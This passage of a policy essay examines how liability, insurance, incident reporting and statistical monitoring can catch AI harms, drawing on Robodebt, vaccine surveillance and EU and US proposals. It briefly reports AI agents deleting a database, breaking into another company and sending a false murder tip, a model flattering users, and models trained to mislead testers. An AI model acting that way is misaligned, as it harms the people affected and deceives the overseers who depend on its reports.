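Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 10,000 losses caused by one AI provider's mistake. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Many earlier policies did not mention AI, so neither the insurer nor the customer could be sure whether they covered it.

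Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did at first. For example, it might pay if a chatbot that used to answer 95% of questions correctly slipped to 85%. Armilla tests the system before insuring it. The policy suits a narrow product with a measurable error rate, like the triage tool, much better than a general-purpose agent.

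The largest developers have little insurance compared with what they could owe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. The full $300 million would be slightly more than the judgment against Tesla.

Compulsory insurance could still improve safety if insurers can check what their customers do. A fair premium for full cover of the €1 billion accident is €10 million a year without the precaution and €5 million with it. A company offered this discount will spend the €2 million on the precaution. If the insurer cannot tell whether a company has taken the precaution, it has to charge everyone the same. The company then has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer now pays for the accident.

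### Whether liability can replace safety rules

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the standard analysis of this question, compares liability and safety rules on four points. Liability works better when firms know more about their risks than regulators do, and it costs less to run because courts act only after harm. Safety rules work better when firms could not pay for the harm or would often escape a lawsuit.

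AI developers know more than regulators about their own systems, even if they were slow to notice the 2026 incidents, so the first point favours liability. The second point also favours liability, at least for products that cause few accidents.

The other two points favour rules. Even if a software firm can pay, most victims may never sue. In a study of New York hospitals published in 1991, fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligent care filed a claim. The triage tool's errors look like ordinary clinical mistakes, so a similar share of its victims would plausibly file claims. If the firm then paid for only 2% of the harm it caused, its position would be much the same as if its assets covered only 2% of what it might owe.

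*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, likewise treats liability and regulation as complements. The EU's Directive links the two. Breaching a safety rule can create a presumption that the product is defective, but compliance protects the manufacturer only if the law required the feature that made the product unsafe. The triage firm therefore has a reason to look for dangers that the rules don't mention.

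Liability is weakest for events that do little damage but reveal a serious danger. The false murder tip from Anthropic's model, for example, caused hardly any loss that someone could claim for, and few of the other agent incidents of 2026 seem to have caused losses large enough to worry companies as rich as OpenAI and Anthropic. The prospect of paying compensation therefore gave the two developers little reason to check whether their tests were offline. A safety rule could have required that check before the tests began.

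## Harms that no single event reveals

Incident reports, investigations and lawsuits all start from an event that somebody noticed, but some harms never produce one. Suppose a welfare agency decides 500,000 benefit applications a year, and its staff wrongly refuse 2% of the applicants, or 10,000 people. The agency then buys software to assess the applications, and wrongful refusals rise to 3%, or 15,000 people. Some of the extra 5,000 people wrongly refused each year will fall behind on their rent. But an official who opens any one of the 15,000 files will find the sort of mistake the agency has always made.

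At a local office with 500 cases a year, wrongful refusals would rise from about 10 to about 15. Chance alone would have produced 15 or more in roughly one year in 12 under the old system, so the manager has little reason to suspect the software. For the whole country, chance moves the yearly total by only about 100, so it cannot explain a rise of 5,000. But to detect that rise, someone has to find out which refusals were wrong and then add up the figures.

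Lawsuits would not help much either. If the software adds its errors to the old ones, the chance that it caused any particular wrongful refusal is one in three (5,000 out of 15,000). A court that asks whether the software more likely than not caused the refusal would have to say no in all 15,000 cases. Applicants can still appeal, because the refusal is wrong whatever caused it, but a successful appeal corrects only one file and does not change the software.

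If recruitment software ranks a woman 40th out of 200 applicants, she cannot tell that a man with the same record would have come 25th. Bias in the ranking appears only when someone compares the results of many men and women with similar qualifications.

Staff can also lose skills too slowly for anyone to notice. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found growths in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed between the two periods. If the decline is real, doctors working without the AI now miss growths in about 60 more patients per 1,000, and no single examination would reveal this.

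The refusals are accidents, the ranking is intended-use harm and the loss of skill is systemic, but a rule triggered only by an event will miss all of them.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented case of harm that continued for years because officials dealt with it one person at a time. The government used the scheme to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid since 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the public inquiry. The scheme estimated a person's fortnightly income by dividing their yearly income by 26, but entitlement to a benefit depended on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight.

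Suppose a student earns nothing for half the year while on benefits, then leaves benefits and earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the other half. The yearly total is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. The robodebt scheme would count that A$500 as undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits, and the student would face a demand for repayment. Students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains. Recipients also had to prove that they owed nothing, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

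The public was criticising the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, and the social policy professor Peter Whiteford warned about its flaw, income averaging, in 2017, as ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* recounts. Oversight agencies held several inquiries, and a tribunal rejected averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But the government did not appeal against the tribunal's decisions, so no higher court ruled on the method, and the tribunal did not publish those decisions, so other recipients could not rely on them.

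The government stopped raising debts on averages alone in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. A judge later said it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The royal commission, which reported in July 2023, heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The preface to its report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable".

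Robodebt matched government data and applied a division sum that officials had chosen. It was not AI, and the preamble to the EU AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Its simple method made the harm easier to find than the benefit software's errors would be. Whiteford could criticise the formula because anyone could understand it, and everyone affected received a demand for money. With a neural network there would be no formula to criticise, and the wrong debts might be scattered among correct ones. Better detection alone would not have ended Robodebt, because the government already knew about the complaints and carried on until it faced a court case about the method itself.

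### The EU's fundamental-rights trigger

The EU AI Act tries to bring some of these harms into incident reporting by treating a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights as a serious incident. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that AI can profoundly affect people's rights when authorities use it to decide who receives benefits or asylum.

The European Commission's draft guidance would limit this trigger to significant, large-scale interference with rights, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The draft's examples include recruitment software that discriminates, credit scoring that excludes certain groups and biometric systems that misidentify people. The draft also covers indirect harm, such as a bank refusing a loan because of a flawed AI assessment (Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes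 draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*). The shortest reporting deadline, two days, applies to a "widespread infringement", which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* describes as a cross-border breach that harms people's collective interests.

The best argument for the trigger is that it treats discrimination the same way as physical injury. Most industries' reporting forms have no place to record discrimination. The Commission's draft guidance would divide reports much as the Act does for medical devices, so a bank would report a major computer failure under financial law and discriminatory loan decisions under the AI Act, as Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains. The authority that receives the report must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, which can demand the system's documentation. An equality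 body could then learn of a pattern that no single applicant could have shown.

Nobody can observe a legal breach directly, as they can a death. Someone has to compare how the system treats different groups, and a lawyer has to judge whether any difference is justified. The provider may be unable to make the comparison, because the employer or agency holds the results and data-protection law restricts the recording of ethnicity. The reporting deadline starts only once the provider has found at least a probable link between its system and the breach, so a provider that doesn't look may avoid having to tell the authorities that it might have helped to break the law. DLA Piper (2025) adds that many terms in the definition are unclear.

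Reports could also overwhelm the authorities. If every flawed loan refusal counted, a bank that decided a million applications a year and wrongly refused 1% of them would generate 10,000 reports. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a study of reporting systems in public health, transport and computer security, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn that broad criteria can hide serious threats among low-priority reports. The draft's "large scale" condition would prevent this, but a provider can know that a breach is large only after measuring many decisions, so the trigger works only if somebody is already monitoring the system. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform in use, but that duty has been postponed along with the other high-risk rules.

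The 5,000 wrongly refused applicants might not be covered even then. The Act lists software that assesses eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, and if the software's errors fell mainly on an ethnic minority, it would probably breach EU equality law. If the errors fell evenly across all groups, the provider could argue that it had broken no EU rule on fundamental rights, since member states largely run their own welfare systems. FRA also warns that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk could leave loopholes, and providers of systems outside that category have no duty to report.

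### How medicine compares observed and expected harm

Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades, because a heart attack caused by a pill looks like any other heart attack. They collect reports from doctors and patients, and the FDA's public database now holds more than 32 million (Lakhan, 2026, *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*). Because the reports don't show how many people took a drug, regulators also compare the number of cases they observe with the number they would expect without it.

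Serradell, Fretta and colleagues (2025), in *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, describe how this works for vaccines. The expected number is:

background rate × number of doses × length of the risk window

The background rate is how often the illness occurs in people who have not had the vaccine, and the risk window is the period after a dose in which the vaccine could plausibly cause it. Suppose an illness normally affects 10 in 100,000 people a year, doctors give 5 million doses, and the window is 42 days. About 58 cases would occur in the window by chance (0.0001 × 5,000,000 × 42/365). If doctors report 90, that is about 1.6 times the expected number, and the regulator should investigate.

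The result depends heavily on the background rate. If the true rate were 15 in 100,000, the expected number would be 86, and 90 cases would be unremarkable. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested the approach on past vaccinations, using some outcomes the vaccines were known not to cause. Most analyses raised false alarms for 20% to 100% of those outcomes, though they missed few real risks. Serradell and colleagues, who work for vaccine manufacturers, report that the method found no new safety problem with COVID-19 vaccines. It was more useful for checking suspicions raised in other ways.

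It is better to compare people who are alike except for the drug they took. In 2018 the FDA noticed that reports of sudden unexplained deaths were more frequent for the long-acting antipsychotic injection paliperidone than for another such injection, risperidone. This was unexpected because the two drugs are chemically very similar. The FDA's monitoring programme, the Sentinel Initiative, then compared patients' death rates in the weeks after they started each drug.

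The FDA's Sentinel system relies on insurance records for more than 100 million people, according to *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system*. The organisations that hold the records run the FDA's standard queries themselves and return only totals. The records show how many people took each drug but often lack clinical detail. From 2016 to 2024, the FDA judged the system insufficient for 333 of the 579 safety concerns it considered.

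### The data that AI monitoring would need

The same calculation could work for the benefit software, and much of the data already exists.

| What the calculation needs | For a vaccine | For the benefit software | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed harm | Cases of the illness after a dose | Refusals that a second check finds to be wrong | The agency and the appeals tribunal |
| Amount of use | Doses given | Applications assessed by each version | The agency and the provider |
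| Period to watch | Days or weeks after the dose | Time until a check or appeal is complete | The agency |
| Background rate | Illness among people without the vaccine | Wrongful refusals without the software | The agency, if it measured them |

Successful appeals are a poor measure of harm because many people never appeal. It is better to recheck a random sample of applications. If the agency knows its old error rate was 2%, experienced staff could re-examine 1,400 randomly chosen applications and have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At an hour per application, this would take one official less than a year.

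Once every office uses the software, nobody can measure the background rate, which is how often staff make errors without it. If staff lose their skills, a later comparison with staff working unaided would make the software look better than it is. An agency could measure its error rate before it buys the software, or keep deciding 1% of applications without it. That would be 5,000 applications a year, enough for a useful comparison.

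No organisation holds all the data for a general-purpose chatbot, because the developer has the conversations and hospitals have the diagnoses. Leaving records where they are, as Sentinel does, would help with privacy, but someone would still have to link a person's conversations to their medical records. For now, this kind of monitoring suits AI tools that an organisation uses to make one kind of decision, which it records, such as whether to grant a benefit or a loan.

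### What complaints can add

Complaints can reveal bias if someone analyses them together. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing each group's share of complaints with its share of all the people a system assessed. Suppose people born abroad make up 10% of benefit applicants but 17.5% of complainants, or 1.75 times their share of applicants. They may simply be more willing to complain. But if they file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per wrongful refusal as the average applicant, the software wrongly refuses them at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average.

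The researchers tried this on American mortgage records, simulating complaints from people whom three large lenders had refused. At the lowest threshold, one version of the test identified a group after an average of 403 to 638 complaints, depending on who complained. In the groups it identified, lenders had refused financially healthy applicants about 1.7 times as often as average. A stricter threshold required thousands of complaints.

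The test requires data on who the applicants are, and it cannot detect errors that fall evenly on every group, because each group's share of the complaints stays the same. It also depends on people knowing they have something to complain about. Duke-Margolis (2026), a white paper on AI in health care, points out that patients often cannot see the AI tools their hospitals use, so it recommends that health systems look for problems themselves.

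Social media is a haphazard substitute for a formal complaints system. Users' posts helped to expose a 2025 OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that this flaw affected many kinds of users and made for funny or shocking posts. A flaw that affects only a few people in a dull way would attract little attention. The researchers want developers, customers such as hospitals, or outside bodies to collect complaints about a particular AI system and decide beforehand what pattern of complaints would lead to action. They knew of no such public system in mainstream use for AI.

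### Proposals from California and Cornell

The California report on frontier AI takes its model of "adverse event reporting" partly from medicine. Bommasani and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report certain harms and letting users report voluntarily. They would start with a short, tightly defined list of harms. This is sensible for a new system, but diffuse harms would probably be added last. They note in a footnote that reporting complements randomised trials and large-scale studies but cannot replace them. Those are the methods that would detect a rise from 2% to 3%.

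The report's proposals on transparency may do more to address diffuse harm. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies hosting AI models could regularly publish usage figures, including the number of downloads, queries or users. These would supply the "amount of use" needed for the calculation. Developers disclose little of this now. In a 2024 transparency index, they scored an average of 15% for information about the effects of their models in use.

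New York's RAISE Act requires the developers of the largest models to report incidents. In a 2026 memo responding to the Act, Matias and Zhang of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab argue that every organisation involved in deploying an AI system should report too. For the benefit software, this would include the agency, which alone can find out whether its refusals were wrong. They also want common standards for reporting and analysing incidents. Without these, nobody could add up figures from different agencies, because one might count every overturned refusal and another only those it blamed on the software.

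Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest. They also warn that reinforcement learning can cause a model to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. Counting outcomes, such as refusals overturned by a tribunal, partly avoids that problem because the count does not depend on anything the model wrote.

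### Which harms incident rules can cover

Incident rules suit harms that a person can recognize from a single case, such as a deleted database, a break-in at another company or a false police tip. The triage patient's death also qualifies, at least after someone compares the ranking with the diagnosis. The triage tool's average error rate and the wrongful refusals do not qualify.

Error rates need routine checks, and a limit set in advance can make a high rate a reportable event. A benefits regulator could require a quarterly random check and a report whenever the estimated rate of wrongful refusals exceeds 2.5%. The agency would have a definite date and a number to report, and would not have to decide whether it had broken the law. The EU could do the same for the AI Act's fundamental-rights reporting trigger by linking it to the monitoring the Act already requires.

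The law can address biased ranking by requiring audits, if it says clearly who must carry them out. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Researchers including Matias checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law lets employers judge for themselves whether their tool is covered, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

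Loss of skill is a matter for employers and professional regulators, because no provider can measure it across a whole profession. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because it was concerned that heavy autopilot use was weakening their skills. Hospitals could likewise have doctors do some examinations without AI and record how many growths they find.

Monitoring alone would not have stopped Robodebt, because the government kept using income averaging despite having good reason to doubt it. Stopping that kind of harm requires courts that can rule on a method as well as on individual cases. The law could require an agency that repeatedly loses on the same point to appeal or stop using the method. Such a rule might have brought income averaging before a higher court in 2017, two years before the government gave it up.
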